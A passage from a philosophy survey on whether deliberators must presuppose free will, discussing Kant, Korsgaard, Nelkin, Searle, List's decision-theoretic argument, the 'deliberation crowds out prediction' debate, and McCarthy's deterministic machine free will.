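So anyone with a free will is subject to morality, but it remains to show that anyone has one. Kant does not think experience could show this, because he holds that everything people can observe, including their own thoughts and choices, has an earlier cause. *Freedom must be presupposed as a property of the will* divides his alternative approach into three steps. First, he sets out to prove, without appeal to experience, that all rational beings are free. Second, he claims that a being that has to view itself as free is really free "in a practical respect". Third, he argues that every rational being has to view itself as free.

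Kant supports this last claim with an argument about judgement. He thinks that nobody can make a judgement while consciously taking it to be directed from outside, because she would then attribute it to an impulse and not to her own reason. Ana cannot think "my father needs surgery, but I only believe this because a hypnotist made me" and still treat the belief as her own conclusion. Likewise, Kant says, someone who decides must regard the decision as coming from her own reasoning, and so she acts "under the idea of freedom".

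Kant's move from having to view oneself as free to being free in a practical respect seems to survive Stroud's objection. By the latter, Kant means only that the laws bound up with freedom hold for a person just as they would if philosophers had proved that her will was free. He explains in a footnote that he chose this route to avoid having to prove freedom theoretically. On his view, Ana is subject to the same laws as someone whose choice nothing had determined, whether or not anything determined hers.

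This claim is plausible for the rules of reasoning. If Ana has to decide, she has to weigh her reasons and avoid contradicting herself, and learning that determinism is true would not excuse her from doing so. The claim is less plausible for duties, at least if people have a duty to do something only when they can do it, as Kant believed. Suppose Ana has promised to be home by Friday and cannot help believing that she will manage it, but every flight is full. Her belief does not make her able to keep the promise. If determinism takes away people's ability to do what they fail to do, all their unfulfilled duties may be like Ana's promise. Kant would then need to show either that people really have the ability or that duty requires only that they regard themselves as having it.

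Kant was not satisfied with the argument either, because he worried that it was circular. People might think of themselves as free only because they already take morality to bind them. He answered that a person can regard herself from two standpoints. When she observes herself, she sees herself as part of the "world of sense", where laws of nature govern all her actions. When she reasons, she is active and must count herself as part of a "world of understanding", where she thinks of her will as independent of natural causes. This does not give her knowledge that her choices are uncaused, because Kant held that nobody can know what things are like in themselves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* reports that philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the argument and whether it works.

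Christine Korsgaard, who wrote the introduction to a 1998 edition of the *Groundwork*, reads Kant as asking whether people have grounds for *regarding* themselves as free. On his own theory there could be no evidence that they are free, so he could not have been looking for it. In *Morality as freedom*, Korsgaard (1989) responds to the complaint that Kant's view seems to require two worlds and leaves unclear how one could influence the other. On her reading, there is one world, which people approach in two ways, sometimes to explain what happens and sometimes to decide what to do. The claim about freedom belongs to the second approach and is not a theory of what causes events.

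She gives the example of someone who knows that a device in her brain will determine everything she does today, working through her thoughts rather than bypassing them. She decides to spend the morning working, realises that the device must have produced this decision, and considers rebelling. But the device would have produced the rebellion too. Knowing about the device doesn't help her choose, so she has to ignore it and decide as if she were free.

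The example is a good answer to anyone who offers determinism as a reason not to bother deciding. It does not support the openness claim, because the device leaves her only one option. It even counts against strong versions of the belief claim, because she fully believes that something is determining her choices and still makes them. This suggests that regarding herself as free means treating a question as one for her to settle by reasons. Korsgaard later built on this idea in her theory of how people constitute themselves as agents.

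*Kant's Demonstration of Free Will, Or, How to Do Things with Concepts* (2016) defends the bolder reading that Kant does demonstrate freedom, but practically. A practical demonstration proves that something exists by bringing it into existence, much as a person can prove that she can make a promise by making one. This would avoid Stroud's objection for anything that thinking can create. Ana can make it true that she is guided by a principle by adopting it and acting on it. But if the past has already ruled out one of her options, she cannot make it available by changing how she thinks about herself.

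It is also doubtful that Kant was trying to show that people have leeway. Ware (2023) argues that Kant regarded the supposed ability to choose indifferently between options as an empty concept. On this interpretation, freedom is a power to initiate action from oneself, and people exercise it only by following the moral law. They can still act immorally, but doing so does not express a genuine ability. Morality presumably permits Ana to take either post, so if Ware is right, Kant's argument could succeed completely without establishing whether both choices are open to her.

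### Nelkin's argument from the reliability of reason

Dana Nelkin's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), defends the stronger conclusion that Kant tried to avoid needing. She argues as follows:

1. Rational deliberators necessarily have a sense of freedom, because of their nature as rational deliberators.
2. If rational deliberators necessarily have a sense of freedom for that reason, then they are free.
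3. Therefore, rational deliberators are free.

Nelkin uses "sense of freedom" to mean a commitment rather than a feeling, namely deliberators' commitment to regarding what they do as up to them, in a sense that makes them answerable for it. Her argument is that people deliberate in order to act for good reasons. Ana would have little reason to spend an evening considering whether her father's needs outweigh her career if she did not think she could act on the answer. Nelkin accepts that a free will sceptic who deliberates therefore has contradictory beliefs. She thinks attributing this sort of irrationality to the sceptic makes sense and gives the best account of the sceptic's situation. Accountability is the most doubtful part of her view, since the child in Chevarie-Cossette's example deliberates without it.

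Nelkin's second premise moves from how things seem to how they are, so her reply to Stroud depends on it. She defends it in two ways, both drawing on the Kantian view that reason cannot be the source of an illusory idea. The first is that reason is a guide to truth, so it could not inevitably give people a false sense of themselves. The second is that reason could not lead people into a state of mind that is unresponsive to reasons. If there were unfree deliberators, they would have the sense of freedom anyway, and that sense would not be responsive to reasons.

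A good guide to truth can still be wrong in a particular case. Eyesight is a good guide to length, but two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal to people who have measured them. Nelkin could reply that people correct their eyesight by reasoning, but have only reasoning to correct their reasoning. Even so, they can use one piece of reasoning to correct another. Ana might presume that she is free while deliberating on Monday, then read an argument on Tuesday that rightly convinces her that she is not. Her reason would have led her to the truth, though not while she was deciding. Kant himself thought that reason naturally leads people into certain illusions, although he blamed their misuse of its ideas rather than the ideas themselves.

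The defence from responsiveness is hard to combine with the first premise. If every deliberator has a sense of freedom whatever her evidence, then that sense does not respond to evidence, even in people who are free. Nelkin therefore has to explain why it is not just luck that free people are right to think they are free.

She could point out that some unshakeable beliefs are true for a good reason. Nobody can be wrong in thinking "I exist", because there has to be someone to think it. Whether deliberating guarantees freedom in a similar way depends on what freedom is. If it is the ability to recognise and act on good reasons, then rational deliberation comes close to being an exercise of it, and it would be no accident that deliberators are free. There would still be exceptions, such as someone who reasons well but cannot act because of a phobia. Nelkin's later work on responsibility relies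 on an ability of this kind, and a determinist can agree that people have it. But if freedom requires that the past left more than one option open, weighing reasons does not seem to guarantee it, and the second premise seems to assert what Stroud said needed proving.

### Searle's gap

John Searle begins from the experience of deciding. In *Rationality in Action* (2001) he attacks what he calls the Classical Model of Rationality, on which beliefs and desires cause rational actions. He thinks that people do not normally experience their reasons as enough to cause what they do. He calls this "the gap", and finds it in three places:

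- **Between reasons and decision.** Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, recalls deciding how to vote in a presidential election. He did not experience the decision as something he could not help.
- **Between decision and action.** Having decided to do something, a person still has to do it, and people with weak wills often don't.
- **Between starting and finishing.** Someone who has begun to learn French or to swim the English Channel has to keep making an effort until she is done.

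Searle says that actions in the gap have causes, but not *sufficient* ones, meaning that the person could still do something else. He finds no such gap in perception. Someone looking at an object in broad daylight from a few inches away, for example, cannot choose what she sees.

Searle also holds that an action without a gap is irrational, according to the summary of *The Chinese Rune Argument* (2001), his response to a symposium on the book. His examples are people acting from compulsion, obsession or addiction. An addict's craving, together with her belief that the drug is in the drawer, may be enough to make her open it. If Ana's desires worked on her like that, weighing them would be pointless. In Searle's view, she selects which of her reasons will be effective.

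But reasons can be sufficient without being like a craving. Suppose the research institute asks Ana to falsify some results, and she sees at once that she could not do it. Her reasons are enough to make her refuse, and she is no less rational than someone who might have gone either way. The addict seems irrational because she would open the drawer even if she had excellent reasons not to, whereas Ana would have acted differently if the institute had asked for something harmless.

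In the symposium, Leo Zaibert objects to a similar weakness. He finds Searle's treatment of the gap obscure, particularly for what Searle calls "recognitional rationality", where being rational seems to consist simply in recognising a reason. A pedestrian who sees a lorry coming and jumps aside is a natural example. If seeing the lorry was enough to make her jump, she acted rationally without a gap. If there was a gap, it is hard to say what she did in it. Tuomela (2002), in a review of *Rationality in Action*, quotes Searle as saying that recognising a reason's validity is enough to guarantee that the person acts on it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasons are never sufficient.

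Tuomela's own objection is about actions that succeed. Someone wants to air a room, forms the intention to do so, and opens the window. Tuomela agrees with Searle that the person's beliefs and desires did not cause the intention, because the will is free. But he thinks that once the intention is formed and nothing goes wrong, the person's whole motivational state is a sufficient cause of this particular action. This does not require a general law that people in such a state always open windows, since the same person might be too weak-willed to get up on another day. He adds that the person remains in charge throughout, monitoring what she does so that it goes to plan.

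Searle could answer that this monitoring is exactly what he thinks a person does in the gap, and that the motivational state is sufficient only if Tuomela counts the monitoring as part of the cause. Tuomela's simpler objection, to Searle's definition of a reason, is harder to answer. The definition requires the agent not to regard the reason as a sufficient cause of her action. But a man may regard the coming rain as both a sufficient reason for carrying his umbrella and a sufficient cause of his doing so, and small children act for reasons without having any view about sufficient causes.

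In Searle's careful formulation, the experience of the gap is that people do not experience their decisions as having sufficient causes. This is weaker than experiencing their decisions as lacking sufficient causes. Someone looking at a tree does not experience the chemical changes in her retina, but that does not mean she experiences the tree as appearing without them. Which of these experiences ordinary people have is a question for surveys.

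Searle does not claim that the experience proves anything. In his 2010 lecture he imagines a waiter offering a diner pork or veal. The diner cannot say that she is a determinist and will wait to see what she decides. Even refusing to choose would make sense to her only as something she freely did. He thinks this makes free will different from colour, because someone convinced that colours are an illusion could organise her life around that belief. But he says that having to presuppose free will is no argument that it is real, which concedes Stroud's point. He adds that determinism seems overwhelmingly likely, given what is known about how the world works.

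The restaurant example may not even show that the diner has to presuppose freedom in Searle's sense. As Kapitan pointed out against Ginet, a determinist can consider her choices effective, so she could think about which dish she prefers and order the veal while believing that her choice was determined.

### Searle's two hypotheses about the brain

Since the experience cannot settle whether the gap is real, Searle asks what the brain would have to be like in either case. On one hypothesis, the gap is only psychological. Ana's beliefs and desires are not enough to cause her decision, but the state of her neurons is. Her experience of freedom would then be an illusion. Kaufmann (2005) explains in *Self-in-a-Vat* that conscious decisions would in this case have no causal power of their own. Searle dislikes the hypothesis partly because he thinks consciousness would give no evolutionary advantage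 without free will. But conscious deliberation could be useful to an animal because it causes better decisions, even if other things cause the deliberation.

On the other hypothesis, the gap extends to the brain itself. As Times Higher Education's *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?* (2002) explains, Searle places the gap between one moment and the next, not between Ana's mind and her brain. He accepts that the state of her neurons at any one moment completely fixes the state of her mind, but on this hypothesis the whole state of her brain now is not enough to determine its whole state a moment later. Consciousness is a feature of the entire system, and through it the system moves towards a decision in a way that is "causal, but not based on causally sufficient conditions" (quoted in *Searle's Rationality in Action*, 2014).

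Searle looks to quantum mechanics for the indeterminism that this hypothesis needs. One worry is that this would make decisions random. According to Mele's review of Searle's later book *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Searle replies that randomness among the smallest parts of a system does not by itself make the whole system random. Conscious decisions could then inherit the indeterminism without the randomness.

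Kaufmann doubts that they would inherit either. Billiard balls consist of the same indeterministic particles as everything else, yet they roll predictably. She also finds it odd that indeterminacy should pass unchanged from neurons to minds when, on Searle's account, other features of the brain become something quite different at the level of the mind. Even if earlier brain states did not determine decisions, it would not follow that a conscious self settles them. The person's habits and skills might settle them instead, or something in her surroundings.

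Mele notes that experts disagree about whether quantum effects survive in the brain. David Hodgson wrote that these effects quickly cancel out in anything as hot, wet and massive as neurons, while Benjamin Libet insisted that nobody knows this. Mele asks whether, if Hodgson is right, people should conclude that nobody has free will or reconsider compatibilism. Searle does not consider this question because he defines free will as incompatible with determinism.

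Searle's defense is that compatibilists change the subject. In the lecture he grants that people who march with signs demanding freedom are not asking for an end to the laws of causation, but he says philosophers worry about a different sense of the word. He may choose his question, but since he also claims that *rationality* presupposes free will, he needs to show that rational decisions require the kind of freedom he has defined. His main support was the claim that sufficient causes make an action irrational, which Ana's refusal to falsify results seems to refute. He himself says that the hypothesis about the brain improves the statement of the problem but does not solve it.

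### Whether determinists can have good reasons

An older argument is about believing, and aims to catch determinists out in the act of defending determinism. Epicurus said that someone who holds that everything happens by necessity cannot criticise anyone who denies it, because by his own account the denial also happened by necessity. J. R. Lucas gave a modern version in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). If determinism were true, he argued, people should treat the determinist's arguments as conditioned reflexes and not as arguments. The reasoning seems to be this:

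1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that anyone believes.
2. If they do, nobody believes anything because there are good reasons for it.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody believes in determinism because there are good reasons for it.

Lucas concluded that determinism cannot be true, but this does not follow, because a claim can be true even when nobody has good reason to believe it. The argument would force determinists to stop claiming that their arguments had persuaded them, but the past might still have fixed everything, including their groundless beliefs. Stroud's objection therefore applies here too, because an assumption people must make when they argue can still be false.

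Epicurus's point is weaker still. A determinist can criticise her opponent hoping that this will cause him to change his mind. She can also say that his view has no evidence, which may be true whether or not he could have avoided holding it.

Most determinists deny that having causes prevents a belief from resting on good reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe drew the key distinction in 1948, in answering a similar argument by C. S. Lewis against naturalism. Some causes of belief, such as wishful thinking, are irrational, and learning that one of them produced a belief is a reason to doubt it. Events in nerve cells are *non-rational*, and learning that they were involved is no reason for doubt, because they occur in good reasoning as well as bad. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane once thought that if the motions of atoms wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs true.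 He later retracted this, because a calculating machine obeys the laws of physics and still gets its sums right.

Suppose Ana believes that her father has heart failure because she has seen his scan. If determinism is true, the past ensured that she would believe this, but it did so through the scan. If the scan had shown a healthy heart, she would have believed something else. Her belief therefore tracks the evidence, which is a large part of believing something for good reasons. Adding indeterminism between the scan and the belief would not help, because she might then have looked at the same scan, with the same training, and concluded that her father was well.

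A defender of Lucas could object that calculators get their sums right only because people who could already reason designed them to. Nobody designed Ana, but medical school corrected many of her mistakes, and natural selection presumably favored ancestors who could tell a sick relative from a healthy one. Neither process gives much assurance about beliefs on a subject as remote from practice as determinism. Determinists therefore have a reason to be modest, and so do libertarians, who went through the same kind of schooling and evolution.

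One version of the argument survives this reply. A determinist who gives reasons for her view seems to be saying that others *ought* to accept it. If people ought to do only what they can do, she is assuming that those who reject determinism could have accepted it. Joseph Boyle, Germain Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen used an argument of this kind in 1976 to defend free choice. How much the argument proves depends on what "could" means when applied to belief.

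### Pettit and Smith on conversation

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith take up that question in "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996) by asking what people assume about each other when they talk seriously about what is true. Suppose Ana's sister says that their father will recover on his own, and Ana shows her the scan. This differs from changing her sister's opinion with a drug, because Ana assumes that there is something her sister ought to believe given the scan, that her sister can recognise this, and that she can change her mind accordingly. If her sister shrugs and keeps her opinion, Ana will think her sister has made a mistake she could have avoided. Pettit and Smith argue that when people treat each other this way, they treat each other as free and responsible believers.

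They then extend the argument to desire and action. When people discuss what is worth wanting and doing, they likewise assume that the other person can see what she has reason to want, and can want it and act on it. If these assumptions are true, people are free and responsible in what they desire and do, as well as in what they believe.

Ana can find out that she was wrong to make these assumptions about a particular person. She might argue with her father while he has a high fever and realise that he is not following. The assumptions are therefore easier to test than Searle's gap. Denying them about everybody is harder, because someone who tries to convince an audience that people cannot respond to reasons is relying on the audience to respond to her reasons. Stroud would point out that her claim might still be true. The best evidence against it is the ordinary observation that people often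 change their minds when someone shows them a scan. But that evidence would be just as good if nobody had noticed that conversation presupposes anything.

The comparison with belief also makes this freedom less demanding than it first seems. Nobody would think Ana's sister a freer believer if, after seeing and understanding a conclusive scan, she could just as easily have kept believing the opposite. If freedom in action is like this, a person who does the right thing for the right reason need not have been able to do otherwise. That ability matters when a person goes wrong, since Ana holds that her sister could have accepted the evidence she ignored. A libertarian will say this is true only if the past left that possibility open, while a compatibilist will say that the sister has a general capacity to follow evidence but failed to use it on this occasion. This is the same dispute about "can"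 as before, but it now covers fewer cases.

The comparison between belief and action is less helpful when reasons are evenly balanced. If the evidence about her father's illness were evenly balanced, Ana could suspend judgement and wait for more. She cannot do the same with the two jobs, because both offers will expire, and if her reasons favour neither, she cannot use her capacity to follow reasons to choose between them.

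## What decision theory assumes about open options

Decision theorists rarely ask whether people are right to think their options are open. They list the options, assume a person could take any of them, and work out which one is rational or which one she will take. If List is right that this makes sense only when the options are really open, economists have been relying on free will without saying so.

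### Menus, preferences and choices

A menu is the set of options a person has at a given time, such as an apple, a banana and a coconut. A preference order ranks the options from best to worst, and a choice function specifies which option the person picks from each menu. In List's example, a person picks the apple from all three fruits, the apple from an apple and a banana, and the banana from a banana and a coconut. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to coconuts would choose this way. If she had picked the banana when only the apple and banana were available, but the apple when there was also a coconut, no fixed preference order would explain her choices.

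Economists like choice functions because choices can be observed and preferences can't. For example, an economist can offer a person several pieces of fruit and watch which one she takes. On the "revealed preference" approach, economists infer her preferences from such choices.

When one choice leads to another, decision theorists represent the choices as a tree. List takes the tree to show what is possible. At any fork, something is possible if it happens on at least one path that continues from there. A theory of rational choice classifies some of these paths as rational, and the others remain possible but irrational.

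### What goes wrong if only one option is possible

By List's definition, a person has free will if she is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control, which means that her beliefs and desires make the difference to what she does. His argument about decision theory covers the first two conditions, and he discusses causal control in other work. Few people would deny that shoppers have goals, so the dispute is mostly about alternatives.

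Suppose Ana asks a decision theorist which of two jobs to take, but the past has made only one of them possible for her. If the theorist counts only that job as an option, his advice is trivial. If he counts both, he may tell her to take the impossible one, which violates the principle that a person ought to do something only if they can. He could say that he is trying to find out which of her apparent options is possible, but List points out that nobody teaches decision theory that way.

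Prediction has a similar problem. The ordinary hypothesis is that when a person can choose between several options, she chooses one that she most prefers. Without alternatives, the hypothesis becomes roughly that when it falsely seems that she can choose between several options, the only possible one is the one she most prefers. List asks who has this false impression. If the chooser has it, economists need to know what she believes before they can specify her menu of options, and they can no longer infer her choice function from her behaviour.

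If the options only have to seem open to the economist, the results are also odd. Imagine a shopper who has noticed only two of the three fruits on a stall. Normally we would say that the economist, who has seen all three, understands her situation better than she does. But if only one of the fruits was ever a possible choice, her view is more accurate, because she has fewer false beliefs about what she could take.

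List also considers counting something as an option for Alice if somebody else in her situation would have taken it. On this definition, if Alice takes the apple and Bob takes the banana, both fruits were options for both of them. But this requires that Alice and Bob were in the same situation, and the natural way to explain that is to say they had the same options, which the definition was supposed to explain.

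List moves from the claim that decision theory needs alternatives to the claim that people have them. Nobody sees gravity, but scientists believe in it because their best explanations of falling objects require it. Physicists likewise inferred the Higgs boson from the traces of its decay. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true, and List applies this reasoning to choice. If the best explanations of human behavior require people to have alternatives, that is a provisional reason to think they do. Someone who regards everything unobservable as a useful fiction can resist the argument, but List thinks it inconsistent to believe in the Higgs boson and treat choice as a fiction.

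### Options as what a person would do if she chose

On the reinterpretations that List rejects, the extra options are either mistakes or drawn from other people's behaviour. A traditional compatibilist would suggest a simpler reading, on which an option is on a person's menu if she would do it were she to choose it.

On this reading, the banana is on the shopper's menu because she would get it if she reached for it, and a mango is not, because the stall has none. Nobody has to believe anything false, and the economist can check the menu by looking at the stall. Alice and Bob are in the same situation if reaching for the same fruit would get it for either of them. What is possible still differs from what is rational, since Alice would get the coconut if she chose it but would be silly to do so. All this can be true in a deterministic world where Alice was always going to take the apple.

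Some decision theorists already use a condition like this. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that something is an option for an agent only if she fully believes she would carry it out if she chose it.

The person with a phobia of red sweets is a much smaller problem for decision theory than for this reading of "can". In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn suggests that decision theory can treat acting from anxiety as ordinary intentional action in which the feared option has a very low utility. An economist can therefore include eating the sweet among her options and correctly predict that she will not eat it. This leaves open the philosophical question of whether she is *able* to eat it, but decision theory does not have to answer that.

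List could reply that advice requires more than this, since telling Ana to take a job that the past has ruled out seems pointless, even if she would take it if she chose it. But advice can help lead her to choose it. If he insists that she "can" follow the advice only when the past has left both jobs open, he is relying on an incompatibilist account of ability, not on decision theory. His definition of free will does require that the past leave more than one option open, but it does not follow that decision theory requires this too. If it doesn't, the comparison with gravity supports a belief in options only in the weaker sense.

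### Gilboa's useful illusion

Gilboa calls free will an illusion because he thinks rationality has two conflicting requirements. People have to consider worlds in which they choose differently, and they have to notice regularities in their own behaviour as they would in anything else. He knows that he will choose coffee over tea and that he will not jump out of the window. But to choose rationally, he has to consider a world in which he jumps, though he thinks he knows that this world is impossible. He concludes that a rational person has to suspend some of what she knows about herself.

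List answers with an example from his own life. He does not drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a bar. He could still order a beer, though it would be irrational given his preferences. He distinguishes this prediction from an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which rests on laws that allow only one outcome. His friends base their prediction on what it makes sense for him to do, and he thinks such a prediction presupposes a choice.

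Gilboa is right that knowing one will not do something differs from knowing one cannot. He knows that he would fall if he jumped, which is one reason he stays inside. He can know both that he will not jump and what would happen if he did, without setting any knowledge aside or falling for an illusion.

However, the bar example does not show that the beer was possible in List's own demanding sense. If determinism is true, someone who knew enough physics could predict his order as they could predict an eclipse. List thinks that goals and choices would still explain human behaviour better, and he may be right. But he still has to explain how a different order can be possible when physics allows only one.

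### Agential possibility

List's answer is what he calls agential possibility. An action is agentially possible if the agent's psychological state leaves it open, whatever her exact physical state is.

Many arrangements of nerve cells could realise Ana's psychological state (her beliefs, wishes and so on), just as many arrangements of molecules give a room the same temperature. A simple example is a world with four physical states, where states 1 and 2 both realise her being undecided between the two jobs. Under the laws of this world, state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4.

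| Physical state before | Psychological state | Physical state after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | 3 | Accepts the hospital post |
| 2 | Undecided | 4 | Accepts the research post |

This world is deterministic because each earlier physical state has exactly one successor. But Ana's being undecided leads to the hospital in one history and to the research post in the other. A complete psychological description of the world would therefore need a fork after "undecided", and that fork is consistent with both physical laws. The Consequence Argument does not rule it out either, because it concerns what follows from the whole physical past, and Ana's psychological state specifies only part of that past.

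Agential possibility does not depend on what anyone knows. The natural objection is that the fork merely reflects ignorance, because Ana is in fact in state 1 or state 2, and anyone who knew which could say what she will do. But a physicist who knew that she was in state 1 would still be right to say that her psychological state could have led to either job, just as someone who knew the position of every molecule in a room would be right to say that the temperature does not fix those positions. Epistemic openness, by contrast, would disappear if Ana learned her physical state and what it leads to.

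The objector can make the point without mentioning ignorance. Suppose that Ana is in state 1. The example shows that someone with exactly her psychology might take the research post, but Ana wanted to know whether *she* can take it, given everything that is true of her. A roulette wheel is open in the same way. If the croupier describes the spin only roughly, both red and black are consistent with the description, even if the exact spin determines the result. List would correctly reply that the ball is not an agent and has no control, but then he needs the other two conditions to make Ana's openness matter more than the ball's.

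It is hard to show that Ana controls which job she takes in this example. By assumption, states 1 and 2 do not differ in anything she believes or wants. Her reasons may explain why she takes one of these two jobs rather than becoming a sailor, but they do not explain why she takes this job rather than the other. Libertarians face a similar objection about undetermined choices, and locating the alternatives in psychology rather than physics does not answer it.

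People whose minds are made up are a harder case for List. Suppose every physical state that could realise a person's preference for soft drinks leads to their ordering one. Then ordering beer is not agentially possible for them, and by List's definition they do not order freely. They order freely only if at least one realisation leads to beer, and whether one does is an empirical question. List says that Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other, could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. This sounds like something Luther could have done in a *different* psychological state, but agential possibility is about the state he was in. A decision tree will not settle whether he could have recanted, because a decision theorist would draw that branch in either case.

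### The bet on one's own action

Gilboa's worry that self-knowledge interferes with choice is related to a more technical thesis, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, someone deciding between options assigns none of them a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, she assigns them no probabilities at all, so while Ana is deciding, she cannot consider herself 70 per cent likely to go home. Spohn and Levi are the best-known defenders of the strong version.

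One of the main arguments for it starts from how decision theorists measure belief. If someone would pay at most 90 for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, they infer that she thinks rain is 45 per cent likely. The method works well for rain because buying the bet does not change the weather, but it fails when the bet is about what she is about to do.

Suppose action A is worth 10 to an agent and action B is worth 9. Someone then offers her a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 2 if she does B.

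| | Refuses the bet | Takes the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Does A | 10 | 9.5 |
| Does B | 9 | 10.5 |

Her best option is to take the bet and do B. Paying 0.5 for a chance to win 2 would normally show that she thought B at least 25 per cent likely, but it doesn't show that here, because she might have been quite sure before the offer that she would do A.

A bet that costs 10 and pays 11.5 also brings a net gain of 1.5 if she does B, so she should take it too, although taking it would normally show that she was at least 87 per cent sure of B. But she should refuse a bet that costs 0.05 and pays 0.55, which anyone who thought B more than about 9 per cent likely would normally accept, because the net gain of 0.5 is too small to make up for doing B instead of A. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the gain and not on the odds, as Spohn pointed out in 1977.

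Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this back to Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by people's choices between gambles. They compare his model to a bank of switches that an agent is free to set. How she sets them shows what she believes about other things. But a gamble on one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it a certain way, so her choice doesn't show how likely she thought that setting was.

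In Levi's version of the argument, someone who prefers A to B should pay anything up to the full prize for a bet on A, because she can make sure of winning. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A, and by Levi's version of the weak thesis B is no longer an option for her. This leads to the more startling conclusion that bad options would stop being options before anyone could use a theory of rational choice to reject them. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that deliberators should assign such probabilities to their options.

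### Whether a deliberator can have probabilities anyway

Rabinowicz concludes from the same examples only that bets are not always a good measure of belief. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees and offers an example. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake until five in the morning worrying about it. The bet would lower his confidence, but that does not mean he had none before it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, make this a general objection to identifying degrees of belief with betting rates.

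Rabinowicz also suggests that someone who doubts whether she will do A after betting on it may be wary of the bet. Levi replies that in his example she chooses the bet and the action together, and is sure that she will carry out what she chooses. His calculation then stands, but it is less interesting, because we already knew that someone who has decided to do something is confident of doing it, and the question was about the time before she decided.

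Hájek finds other weak steps in Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may still have to work out which option is rational, and until she does, the irrational options remain serious possibilities for her. And if she is certain that she will drink red wine, she is still able to drink white.

Levi thinks that probabilities for one's own options are useless to a deliberator, because she cannot use them to work out what her options are worth. He does not claim that they are incoherent in themselves. Spohn makes a similar point. To choose between two jobs, Ana needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like that outcome. A model of her decision can leave out how likely she is to choose each job, because she does not need that probability to compare them.

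But the probabilities may have other uses. Hájek imagines someone choosing between two universities when one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, though she is still deciding. He also notes that an agent's probabilities for their own actions are tied to their probabilities for many other events. If he is deciding whether to holiday in Italy or Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then on the strong thesis he can have no view about how likely she is to worry.

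Rabinowicz shows how tight these connections can be. Suppose Ana thinks her sister is 80 per cent likely to stay in town if Ana comes home, and 40 per cent likely to stay if she does not. Ana also thinks she is two-thirds likely to come home if her sister stays, and one-quarter likely if her sister leaves. The only probability of her coming home that fits all four numbers is one half. A defender of the strong thesis has to say that Ana lacks at least one of the four. This isn't absurd, because she doesn't need the last two to choose a job, but it shows that the ban rules out more than it first appears to.

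In some theories, an agent's probabilities for her own actions are part of deliberation. On Brian Skyrms's account, a deliberator starts with some probability of taking each option, works out which options look better than her current state of indecision, and raises their probabilities. She repeats this until one option is almost certain. This model of deciding is coherent, so it is hard to maintain that deliberation always excludes self-prediction.

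James Joyce thinks that deliberators can predict their own actions because they create the evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about the actions open to her are so closely tied to the causes of those actions that the evidence she creates can outweigh any evidence from the past. Ana may know that she has always gone home when the family needed her, but once she starts to settle on the research post, her own leaning is better evidence of what she will do. Joyce concludes that a deliberator may legitimately ignore any evidence about how she is likely to choose.

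Liu and Price think this puts Joyce much closer to Levi than either Joyce or Levi supposed. When Ana settles on a job, Joyce counts her state as a kind of belief about what she will do, while a follower of Ramsey would call it an intention. Both agree that she reaches it by thinking about the jobs and not by studying her own record. This seems right for the last stage of a decision. The salary offer is different, because the person who receives it becomes more likely to accept before she has formed any intention, and an outsider could make the same estimate for the same reasons.

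Spohn connects the thesis with free will by arguing that if an agent's model contains no probabilities for her present options, it contains no causes of them either, so her actions are free from her own point of view. He admits that an observer will find causes and perhaps even determinism. But he denies that the observer's view is primary, because psychologists cannot explain what people do without some idea of what it would be rational for them to do. He thinks even Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows every physical fact and law, would have to understand rational norms to see what people were doing. This may all be true, but a psychologist who uses norms of rationality to explain Ana's choice is still explaining what caused it. The freedom Spohn describes is therefore compatible with determinism, and he calls himself a compatibilist of an unusual sort.

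### Deterministic programs that choose

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related claim that an outside observer can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about him and even if he decides without any randomness. The example is someone who defies every prediction he is shown. But a very short computer program could do the same by turning right whenever it reads "left" and left whenever it reads "right". Nobody can show this program a correct prediction, though an observer who keeps her prediction to herself can be right every time. The limit comes from showing a prediction to the person or program it is about, and it would exist even in a fully deterministic world.

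John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that a deterministic machine could have a modest kind of free will, which he called "simple deterministic free will." The machine first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then does the one with the result it ranks highest. Chess programs work like this. They list the legal moves, most of which they will never make, and compare the positions that would follow. The code and the position on the board determine which move such a program makes, but unlike a stone rolling down a hill, the program finds its move by using a simplified theory in which several moves are possible.

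In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already proposed a definition of "can" for a part of a machine. They imagined cutting the wires that carry the part's output and sending in signals from outside instead. The part can bring about a result if some series of these signals would bring it about, whatever the part was actually going to send. This definition is close to the compatibilist's menu and has the same weakness, because a jammed part that could never send the right signal still counts as able to bring about the result. Cutting the wires is also much like what Spohn does when he removes the causes of an action from the agent's model.

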